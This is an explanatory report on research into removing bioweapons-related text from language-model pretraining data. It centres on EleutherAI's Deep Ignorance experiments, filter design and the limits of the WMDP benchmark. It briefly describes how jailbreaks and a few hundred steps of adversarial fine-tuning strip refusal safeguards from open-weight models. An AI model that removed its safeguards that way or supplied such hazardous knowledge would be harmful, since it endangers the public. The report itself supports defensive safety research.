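# Experiments on language models pretrained without hazardous text

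## How a filtering experiment is built

Hazard filtering means removing text about a dangerous subject, such as biological or chemical weapons, from a language model's training data, in the hope that the model will be unable to help anyone with that subject, however cleverly they ask. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tested this by training one model on filtered text and another on the same text with the hazardous part left in, then comparing what the two could do.

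### How a model takes up facts

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The training corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, mostly web pages, which software splits into tokens (words and pieces of words). At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Loss measures how bad the predictions are, so a lower loss on text held back from training means the model predicts new text better. The model learns facts through this same process. It predicts the end of "the capital of Mongolia is" more accurately if its weights somehow hold the answer, and over hundreds of billions of tokens they come to hold a great many such answers.

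Researchers can study how a model learns facts by adding invented ones to its pretraining text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, including one about a firm called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed paraphrases of them into the text at controlled rates. The models answered multiple-choice questions at about chance level on facts that never appeared, and accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the number of paraphrases. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar pattern for real facts, finding that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) both describe earlier work with fictional facts in which each exposure added a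 little knowledge, which then faded unless the model saw the fact again.

This result is partly encouraging for filtering. A model doesn't learn a fact it never sees, at least when it cannot work the fact out from anything else. Invented facts guarantee that condition, but real biology does not. The logarithmic curve is less encouraging. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of exposures, cutting them from 1,000 to 100 lowers accuracy about as much as cutting them from 100 to 10. A filter that misses a tenth of the documents on a subject may therefore leave the model with far more than a tenth of the knowledge.

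### Why take the text out

Most safeguards are added after pretraining. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In refusal training, those examples show the model declining dangerous requests. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so a user who finds the right wording (a jailbreak) may still get it out. Anyone who can download the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away or train the model directly on hazardous text, which is called adversarial fine-tuning.

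Unlearning methods change a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, usually by interfering with its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it reads. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes the model so that text on the subject it should not know produces activations that point in a random direction, while activations on other text stay as they were. Circuit breaking trains small add-on sets of weights at several layers, which push the activations for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction and leave those for harmless text unchanged. Filtering experiments repeatedly use both methods, either as baselines to compare with filtering or as a second layer of protection on top of it.

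*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have consistently needed no more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo safeguards added after pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. This makes it appealing to act earlier, by filtering the pretraining data. In a blog post on EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project, the researchers reason that even a fully jailbroken model is of little use to an attacker if it is ignorant of the subject.

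Filtering faces objections even before anyone runs an experiment. A model might need some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise a dangerous request. A filtered model might also make effective use of hazardous text that a user or a search tool supplies, since filtering affects only the knowledge stored in the weights. Much of the relevant text is also dual-use. A page on virology that helps a vaccine researcher could conceivably help someone who wants to cause harm.

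### The paired design

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes a controlled pretraining experiment as training models from scratch to isolate the effect of a single intervention. In a filtering experiment, the intervention is a change to the training data, and the procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers run a classifier over every document in the corpus. It may be as crude as a list of keywords or as elaborate as another language model, and it gives each document a score for how likely it is to belong to the target domain.
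2. They remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold.
3. They train one model on what remains and another on the original corpus. Architecture, training settings and number of tokens are the same for both. The model that read everything is the unfiltered baseline.
4. They give both models the same tests. Some cover the target domain, usually through a weapons-proxy evaluation such as the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP, whose questions are safe to publish. Others cover the retained domain, which is everything the model should still learn.

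If the two models differ only in their training data, the gap between their scores estimates the effect of that data. EleutherAI bases its causal claims on this comparison. The models are trained from scratch because a model already trained on hazardous text does not lose that knowledge when later training data omits it. Two runs on identical data can still end with slightly different scores if the starting weights or the order of documents differ, so a gap of about a point between one pair of models is weak evidence that the data made a difference.

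The baseline must also have the knowledge that the filter is meant to remove. A small model that knows no virology will score at chance with or without a filter. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained until the baseline reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in for hazardous material.

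The procedure above is document filtering, which keeps or discards each document whole. Token filtering acts on individual tokens within a document. An article on growing vegetables without soil may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence, and a token filter aimed at medicine can filter out those words and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford do this in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context, but the training algorithm ignores its predictions of them. With removal, the algorithm also ignores those predictions, but a placeholder replaces each flagged token so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may learn something from the flagged tokens. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

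### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 20 are hazardous, 100 are harmless biology, and 880 are about other subjects such as football and tax law. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1. A strict threshold removes every document that scores above 0.1, while a loose one removes only those that score above 0.9.

| | Strict (above 0.1) | Loose (above 0.9) |
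|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 79 | 15 |
| Hazardous documents removed, of 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 1 | 8 |
| Harmless biology lost, of 100 | 55 | 3 |
| Other harmless documents lost, of 880 | 5 | 0 |

The strict filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 24% of what it removes is hazardous (its precision). The loose filter has a recall of 60% and a precision of 80%. The harmless documents that a filter removes (false positives) come mostly from the retained domain closest to the hazardous material, because a paper on flu vaccines looks much more like a paper on weaponised flu than a sports report does. The strict filter removes 6% of the harmless documents overall but more than half of the harmless biology documents, so a test of general knowledge alone can miss the damage.

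Real filters can also catch nearly all the target documents while flagging many others by mistake. The keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, but its precision was 44%. They tried two thresholds for the classifier that reviewed the flagged documents, and raising it from 0.0105 to 0.5 cut the share of annealing documents removed from about 5% to about 2%. Thresholds can't be compared across classifiers, so 0.5 in one experiment may be stricter than 0.1 in another. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) treat the threshold as a way for developers to balance safety against usefulness to suit their purpose.

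The 20 hazardous documents in the invented corpus are known in advance, but nobody knows exactly which documents in a real corpus are hazardous. *Deep Ignorance* used a pretraining corpus of about 410 million documents. If a filter missed one hazardous document for every thousand documents in that corpus, about 410,000 would remain. A filtered corpus is therefore free of hazardous text only by the standard of the classifier that filtered it. *No Safe Dose* (2026) makes the same point about image generators. Subject matter is also not quite the right criterion for filtering. Rathi and Radford point out that the developer wants to remove whatever makes a model more capable in the target domain, and some text may do that without containing any of the domain's knowledge.

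### What takes the place of the removed text

The strict filter leaves 921 documents. If the baseline is trained on 1,000, the filtered model needs 79 more. Otherwise, it may do worse on every test just because it had less training.

One solution is to add fresh text. Chen and colleagues built their filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so that both models saw the same number of examples. In the invented corpus, this restores the volume but recovers little of the lost biology. The fresh documents pass through the same filter, and only about four of the 79 would be harmless biology, bringing the total to 49, compared with 100 in the baseline. Another solution is to repeat some of the remaining documents. This needs no additional data, but the model sees the repeated facts an extra time and gets no new information. O'Brien and colleagues did this, training their filtered models for slightly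 more than one pass through the data to match the baseline's 550 billion tokens.

They also replaced flagged documents with scientific text that the keyword list had caught and the second classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science in the data roughly constant. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the filter and the added text. For example, if 79 cleared biology papers fill the gap, the filtered model is trained on 124 harmless biology documents and the baseline on 100. If the filtered model's biology score then holds steady, that result reflects both changes. This combination is probably the right one to test for a developer deciding what to do, but it is a poor guide to how much removal alone lowers the score. Measuring that would require a third model, trained on the added text with the hazardous text still in.

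Annealing, a short last stage of pretraining also called midtraining, can spoil the comparison too. It uses selected high-quality text, often with a larger share of science. In *Deep Ignorance*, annealing made up 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, and one collection of academic papers supplied 23% of the annealing data. Such text is more likely than an average web page to contain hazardous detail. Timing may also matter, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs in their own runs that text seen late in training has a disproportionate influence on the finished model. A developer who filters the main corpus but not the annealing data could therefore teach the model much of what the filter kept out. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for both stages, and in some models they filtered one stage more strictly than the other.

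### Why there are so few experiments

Every pair requires two training runs, and every further threshold or replacement policy requires another. In *Deep Ignorance*, one run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model described above took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for comparable chips, which puts such a run at roughly $23,000 to $47,000. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. These are small models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for the models it released, so training an unfiltered counterpart to a model in that class purely for comparison would be expensive.

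Bordt and Pawelczyk propose to save money by running many experiments inside a single training run. Their ten experiments together altered 1.8% of the training data. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so a hazard-filtering experiment would probably be harder to combine with others in one run.

Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that companies with enough money for these experiments avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risk. They usually publish only a sentence or two. OpenAI's model card for its open-weight model, which Goldman quotes, mentions filtering for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues looked at several such statements in 2025 and found that none gave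 precise details of what the developer had removed, how much it had removed, or how it had judged the outcome.

Even a detailed statement about filtering would not be evidence of its effect without an unfiltered baseline. Suppose a filtered model scores 35% on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge. If an otherwise identical unfiltered model scores 60%, the filter had a large effect. If that model scores 36%, the filter had almost none, and the low score reflects a small model or a corpus that contained little biology before filtering. The developer's definition of "harmful" also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of the model's safety work, but the categories it names are personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

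## What the tests of hazardous knowledge measure

EleutherAI used the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge, as did Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. The case for filtering therefore depends heavily on what a WMDP score means.

### Where the questions come from

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, count 1,273 questions on biology (WMDP-Bio) and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The benchmark's two lead authors came from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley.

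The writers started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. The biology questions cover the history of biological weapons, dual-use virology, methods for rebuilding and altering viruses, and developments that make such work easier. The chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to using a finished weapon, and the cybersecurity questions cover an attack from scouting the target to what the intruder does once inside.

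A public test made of dangerous questions would help an attacker, so Li and colleagues aimed for a middle level of hazard. Their scale runs from the fact that mitochondria power the cell to a recipe for smallpox, and WMDP is at about the level of expert virology. Its questions cover knowledge that comes before dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. Specialists removed any question they thought sensitive, and two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

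Proxy questions measure hazardous knowledge only if accuracy on them rises and falls with accuracy on the dangerous questions. To check this, the benchmark's developers used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested two open models before and after applying an unlearning method to each, and accuracy on the withheld questions was close to accuracy on the public ones every time. This is encouraging, but with only 122 questions, a score has a standard error of about four percentage points. The same people also wrote both sets in the same format, so the withheld questions probably share any weakness in the public ones. Finally, the check involved unlearning rather than filtering, and a filter could catch the documents behind the public questions but miss the ones behind the withheld questions.

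### From answers to scores

The simplest measure is raw accuracy. The evaluator gives the model a question with four options, labelled A to D, and takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would average 25% accuracy.

Because of that floor, a raw percentage makes a filter look weaker than it is. Suppose the unfiltered baseline scores 60% and the filtered model 35%. Accuracy has fallen by 42% of its starting value, but most of what remains is what a coin-tossing model would get anyway. Chen and colleagues correct for this by counting only accuracy above chance:

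share retained = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (baseline accuracy − 25%)

In the example this is 10/35, or 0.29, so the filter removed 71% of the baseline's performance above chance. The formula assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge would score 25%, which is not quite true on WMDP.

Loss needs no questions at all. For a held-out text of N tokens, such as a virology paper, it is the average surprise per token:

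loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Some experimenters instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Chen and colleagues used it to check whether filtering had made their models worse at predicting prose and code. They scored each filtered model as 2 minus the ratio of its perplexity to the baseline's, so a model with a perplexity of 10.5 against a baseline of 10 would score 0.95.

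Loss changes smoothly and works for models too small to answer exam questions. But much of the loss on a virology paper reflects how papers cite each other, how they describe their methods and which rare words they use, rather than virology itself. A filtered model could predict all of these less well without lacking any fact that matters.

Loss on the correct answer narrows the measurement to the fact in question. The evaluator supplies the question and computes −log p(correct answer | question), usually averaged over the answer's tokens. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) uses a similar measure, the probability per token of the correct answer, to judge unlearning on WMDP. Loss on the correct answer detects changes that accuracy misses. If the correct answer's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.25 while the most probable wrong answer stays at 0.20, the loss rises but accuracy does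 not change. But this loss does not compare the correct answer with wrong ones written in the same vocabulary, as accuracy does. A model that rarely saw virology terms may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers.

### Scoring well without knowing the biology

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. This works because question writers tend to add qualifications to the true answer and leave the false ones short. The team's unfiltered baseline model, which they stopped training soon after it passed 50%, scored 52.8%. Choosing the longest option therefore scores within seven points of the baseline without using any knowledge of biology.

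This also undermines the chance-adjusted score. A filtered model with no knowledge of biology would score 46% by always picking the longest option, and the formula would count this as retaining about 76% of the baseline's performance.

The EleutherAI team built two repaired subsets to deal with this. For the first, the team showed three larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) the four options without the question. The models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. Llama 3.3 has a reported knowledge cutoff earlier than WMDP's release, so it had probably not memorised the answers. All three models were right on 405 questions, whereas if they had guessed independently, they would all have been right on about 20. The team removed those 405 and kept the other 868, which it calls the robust subset.

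On the 868 questions that remain, the three models scored between 27% and 34% without seeing the question, not far above chance. EleutherAI's much smaller baseline, which did see the question, scored 43.2%. Some of that score very likely reflects real knowledge.

The screening probably also removed some questions that test real knowledge. One of them asks about the function of an enzyme in influenza viruses, and only one of its options correctly describes how those viruses copy themselves. A model can choose that option without reading the question by using its knowledge of influenza. The strict filter also lowered scores on the removed questions by 24 points, compared with about nine points on the robust ones, which suggests that the removed questions also depended on the filtered biology.

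The second subset is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the list of options. The evaluator runs the model four times, once for each answer, and scores each answer by its average log probability per token:

score(answer) = (1/number of tokens in the answer) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division, long answers would almost never have the highest score, because every additional token lowers the total. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the options or those that ask which of the following is most harmful. OpenAI's o3 model identified 197 such questions, and removing them left 1,076.

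| Question set | Questions | EleutherAI's unfiltered baseline | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 52.8% | 72.4% |
| Answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.3% | 89.1% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.2% | 64.6% |
| Cloze subset | 1,076 | 36.3% | 46.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size that had far more training, shows the same pattern as the baseline, so the inflated scores come from the questions rather than a quirk of EleutherAI's models. The cloze test can miss knowledge, because a model gives a low probability to a correct answer in unusual wording even if it knows the fact. But the test prevents models from comparing options, and EleutherAI's filtered models scored close to 25% on it, so 25% looks like a fair floor there. At least 671 questions belong to both subsets, so the two are not independent checks.

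O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether filtering had lowered scores by removing exam-style text, leaving the model worse at multiple choice in general. They trained the baseline and a filtered model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training split of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark covering 57 subjects, after removing anything that matched their keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points, so lack of practice with the format does not seem to explain the gap.

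### Little room to fall

EleutherAI's baseline scored only 18 points above chance on the robust subset and 11 points above on the cloze subset. Anthropic's baseline was weaker. It scored 33.7% on WMDP, where chance is 25%, so even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only about nine points.

The closer the baseline's score is to chance, the more an error in the filtered model's accuracy changes the share of the capability retained. A one-point error changes that share by about three percentage points when the baseline is 60%, and by more than 11 when it is 33.7%. Errors of that size are common, since a score of 43% on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A statement that filtering removed "a third" or "half" of a capability therefore means little without the baseline's score.

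The benchmark also fails for the strongest models. GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on an early version of WMDP-Bio in 2024, and by June 2025 Ho and Berg considered WMDP largely saturated, with leading models scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. A very capable filtered model might still do well by reasoning from the biology left in its training data.

It's also unclear how results from weak pairs carry over to stronger ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, a filter that leaves a small model scoring at chance could leave a large one with usable knowledge from the documents the filter missed.

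### Filters and tests from the same source

Along with the benchmark, Li and colleagues released a corpus for unlearning research. It contains 24,453 papers on the target topics, including those used to write the biology questions, and a separate set of general biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from this corpus. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then discarded terms found mostly in the general biology papers. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They used the same corpus to train the classifier that reviewed flagged documents.

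The filter and the test therefore draw on the same literature. A fall in the WMDP score shows that the filter removes what WMDP covers, but not whether it also removes hazardous knowledge that WMDP omits, whether by accident or on purpose.

How much this matters depends on how closely the filter follows the test. The blocklist is very broad, with terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine" that occur far outside the subjects of the questions. The team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, so that the classifier would recognise the material in other forms. The filter therefore probably catches a lot of hazardous text that no WMDP question is about. Researchers could check this by building the filter without one of WMDP-Bio's six topics and then testing the models on that topic.

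Anthropic's filter is less closely tied to WMDP. The team trained its main classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and used WMDP when comparing classifiers. They had no labelled documents for that comparison, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful documents, and the ordinary version answered MMLU chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless ones. The team then ranked the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

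The best classifier on these documents was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by a much smaller fine-tuned model with 0.94. But when the team added the prompted classifier as a second step after the fine-tuned one, the resulting filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the generated ones. The classifier test, though it was made from WMDP questions, did not predict the filter's effect on the WMDP score, and the team found the problem only through the pretraining runs.

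### Medicine in place of weapons

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, which avoids WMDP's problems. Their result applies to weapons only if filtering affects both kinds of knowledge in the same way, and there are reasons to expect either a stronger or a weaker effect on weapons knowledge.

Medicine is probably harder to remove in one respect, because the web repeats common medical facts many times, in news stories, forums and advice pages. A filter that catches 99% of the mentions of a common drug may still leave hundreds. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of exposures, as in the experiments with invented facts, those hundreds could still teach a model a good deal about the drug. A detail from a specialist paper might appear in only a handful of documents, and the same filter could remove all of them.

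In another respect, medicine may be easier to filter. It is a whole field with its own vocabulary, so a classifier can recognise most of it easily. Weapons knowledge is a small part of several fields, and the same laboratory method may be routine in one paper and alarming in another. In their review, Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering out an entire scientific or engineering domain can give durable protection, while filtering out a narrow scientific topic does not. Filtering out a narrow topic leaves related material in the training data, and a model might work out the missing part from it. They consider it unsettled whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from text that a filter has correctly judged harmless.

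A medical experiment is therefore good evidence about the method, such as whether filtering tokens does less collateral damage than filtering documents, but weaker evidence about how much weapons knowledge a given filter would leave behind.

### Knowing facts and helping with laboratory work

WMDP tests whether a model can recognise a correct statement. Someone attempting dangerous work would need other help from a model, such as a plan, an explanation of why an experiment failed, and advice on what to try next. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a model which has memorised a sentence may do as well on a question as one that understands the concept, and that many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

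They argue that a low score on the benchmark is still informative, because a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, though one that scores high may or may not be dangerous. This suits filtering experiments, where researchers look for low scores. But a small model would be of little use to an attacker even without filtering, so a low score after filtering doesn't show that the filter prevented any real assistance.

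The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a harder test than WMDP. It covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, often with images, and its writers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The test-taker has to identify every correct statement in a list, so WMDP's 25% floor from guessing does not apply. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP, whose questions remind them of a science quiz. They base this on the content of the questions and do not report how closely models' scores on the two tests correlate.

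Leading models now do very well on tests of this kind. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, every model compared scored between 48.3% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, above the human-expert reference. The test covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their weapons potential.

Models that score well on these tests can also help people solve biology problems at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, some with access to several leading models and some with only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could.

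The advantage was much smaller in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. In cell culture, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the internet-only group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

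So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, and its mid-2025 models are well behind those of late 2026. Still, Hong and colleagues had picked the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences when participants needed specific ones, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If high benchmark scores are such a weak guide to laboratory success, a ten-point fall on WMDP is very little evidence of how much harder an attacker's work has become.

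No one seems to have published VCT results or a laboratory trial comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered baseline. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. report only multiple-choice and cloze results for hazardous knowledge. Running VCT on EleutherAI's pair would probably reveal little, because the models read only text, have not been trained as assistants and would both probably score near the bottom. A laboratory trial would need a far more capable pair and many participants. Hong et al. could not reliably detect the difference between participants with access to leading models and those without, and the difference between a filtered model and an unfiltered one is likely to be smaller.

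## Deep Ignorance: what the filtered models knew

EleutherAI ran the *Deep Ignorance* experiment with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. O'Brien and colleagues released the results in August 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They trained an unfiltered baseline and five filtered models of the same size. Every filtered model scored lower than the baseline on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, while scores on most general benchmarks hardly changed. There is good evidence that filtering reduced hazardous knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the models kept their knowledge of harmless biology.

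### The models and their training text

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open model from EleutherAI. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a corpus of English web pages already screened for quality. Annealing added 50 billion tokens. Half came from DCLM pages not used in pretraining, and most of the rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and Flan, a large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers.

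The team wanted the baseline to do well on WMDP-Bio, so they put more science into the annealing data than OLMo 2 used, the open model whose recipe they broadly followed. A higher baseline score has more room to fall, which makes the effect of filtering easier to measure. But the extra science probably also brought more hazardous detail into this annealing stage than an ordinary one would contain.

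### A blocklist, then a classifier

The first stage of the filter is the keyword blocklist. A document containing fewer than two blocklist terms stays in the corpus without further checks. About 92% of pretraining documents and 91% of annealing documents pass this stage. The search is simple enough to run on ordinary processors.

The second stage reviews the documents that the blocklist catches. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text. Its 198,184 training documents included the WMDP papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

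O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with three short texts. Advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens goes to the classifier because it contains the word "pathogens", and the classifier clears it. A text that starts to list the steps for creating a pathogen also goes to the classifier, which rejects it. A sentence about Albert Camus passes the blocklist, so it never reaches the classifier.

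The team built two filters from the blocklist and the classifier. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document it catches, which comes to 8.42% of pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining. In annealing, it adds the classifier, which cuts the share removed to 4.96%, and makes up the shortfall with documents that the classifier cleared. The two filters therefore treat ten-elevenths of the training text identically, so any difference between the resulting models comes from annealing or from chance.

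For one of the last two models in the grid, the team applied both stages of the filter in pretraining and annealing. For the other, they applied both stages in pretraining but only the blocklist in annealing. For a fifth model, they used the higher classifier threshold, 0.5. This "extra weak" filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

### What the filter costs to run

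The team measured cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. One training run took

8.32 × 6.86 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

where 8.32 is the number of operations per parameter per token in the team's own runs. The most expensive version of the filter, with both stages in both phases of training, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as many. About half of that went on generating the rewritten papers for the classifier's training. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took only about 0.25% of the training compute.

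Most of the compute used for filtering depends on the size of the corpus rather than the model, so its share of the total would shrink for a larger model. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would need about ten times as much compute, and the same filter would add less than 0.1%.

Filtering looks more demanding when measured in chip time. It took about a day and a half on a cluster of 80 H100 chips. If the team had all 80 for the whole period, that is about 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 needed to train one model. The chips must have been running far below capacity for most of that time. Still, a developer needs to filter a corpus only once and can then train any number of models on it.

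### Why both filters remove too much

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text rather than risk missing hazardous documents. This was sensible because the experiments with invented facts suggest that even a few missed documents can matter, while a harmless fact in a wrongly removed document probably appears elsewhere in the corpus.

The blocklist ignores context. The classifier considers context, but its threshold is 0.0105, so it rejects a document if it gives any part even a 1.1% probability of being hazardous. When Llama labelled web pages to train the classifier, the team also told it to count borderline cases as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID.

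As a result, even the weak filter removed a lot of irrelevant text. Random samples of what it took out of the annealing data include:

- an article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a news report on oil prices and the Omicron variant
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring
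- a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease
- a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients.

Academic papers made up a large part of the removed text, and many of them were probably as harmless as the last two examples. The team did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. They accept that its false-positive rate is probably high.

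The blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the documents with little effect on most benchmarks. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues and led them to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

### Scores on hazardous knowledge

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline's model card, lists the scores of every model in the experiment. The first two score columns below are for the two repaired subsets of WMDP-Bio, where lower is better and chance is 25%. The other columns are for general benchmarks, where higher is better.

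| Filter in pretraining / annealing | Robust subset | Cloze subset | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Blocklist / blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Blocklist / both stages (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
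| Both stages / blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% |
| Both stages, threshold 0.5 (extra weak) | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% |

The strong filter lowered the score by 7.6 points on the robust subset and 11.9 points on the cloze subset. The weak filter lowered the scores by 9.0 and 9.6 points, respectively. With this many questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.3 points on the robust subset and 2.0 on the cloze subset, so all four drops are more than three times the standard error. The team trained only one model per setting, but all five filtered models scored below the baseline on both subsets, so an unlucky training run is not a plausible explanation for the drops.

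The differences among the filtered models are mostly too small to interpret. The weak filter did slightly better than the strong one on the robust subset and slightly worse on the cloze subset, and both gaps are close to one standard error.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien announced the results and described the filtered models as "nearly at random chance" on these tests. This fits the cloze scores of 24.4% and 26.8%, which are both within sampling error of the 25% expected by chance, but not the multiple-choice scores, which stayed nine to ten points above chance. On the robust subset, the strong filter removed 42% of the baseline's above-chance score, and the weak filter removed 50%.

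Two things could explain the gap between the tests. The filtered models may still have some relevant knowledge, enough to recognise a right answer in a list but not to give it a high probability without seeing the options. Or they may be picking answers by elimination and style. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, since the larger screening models scored up to 34% on the robust subset from the options alone. The filtered models also scored 49% (strong) and 57% (weak) on the discarded questions, so they kept at least some of their ability to exploit the options.

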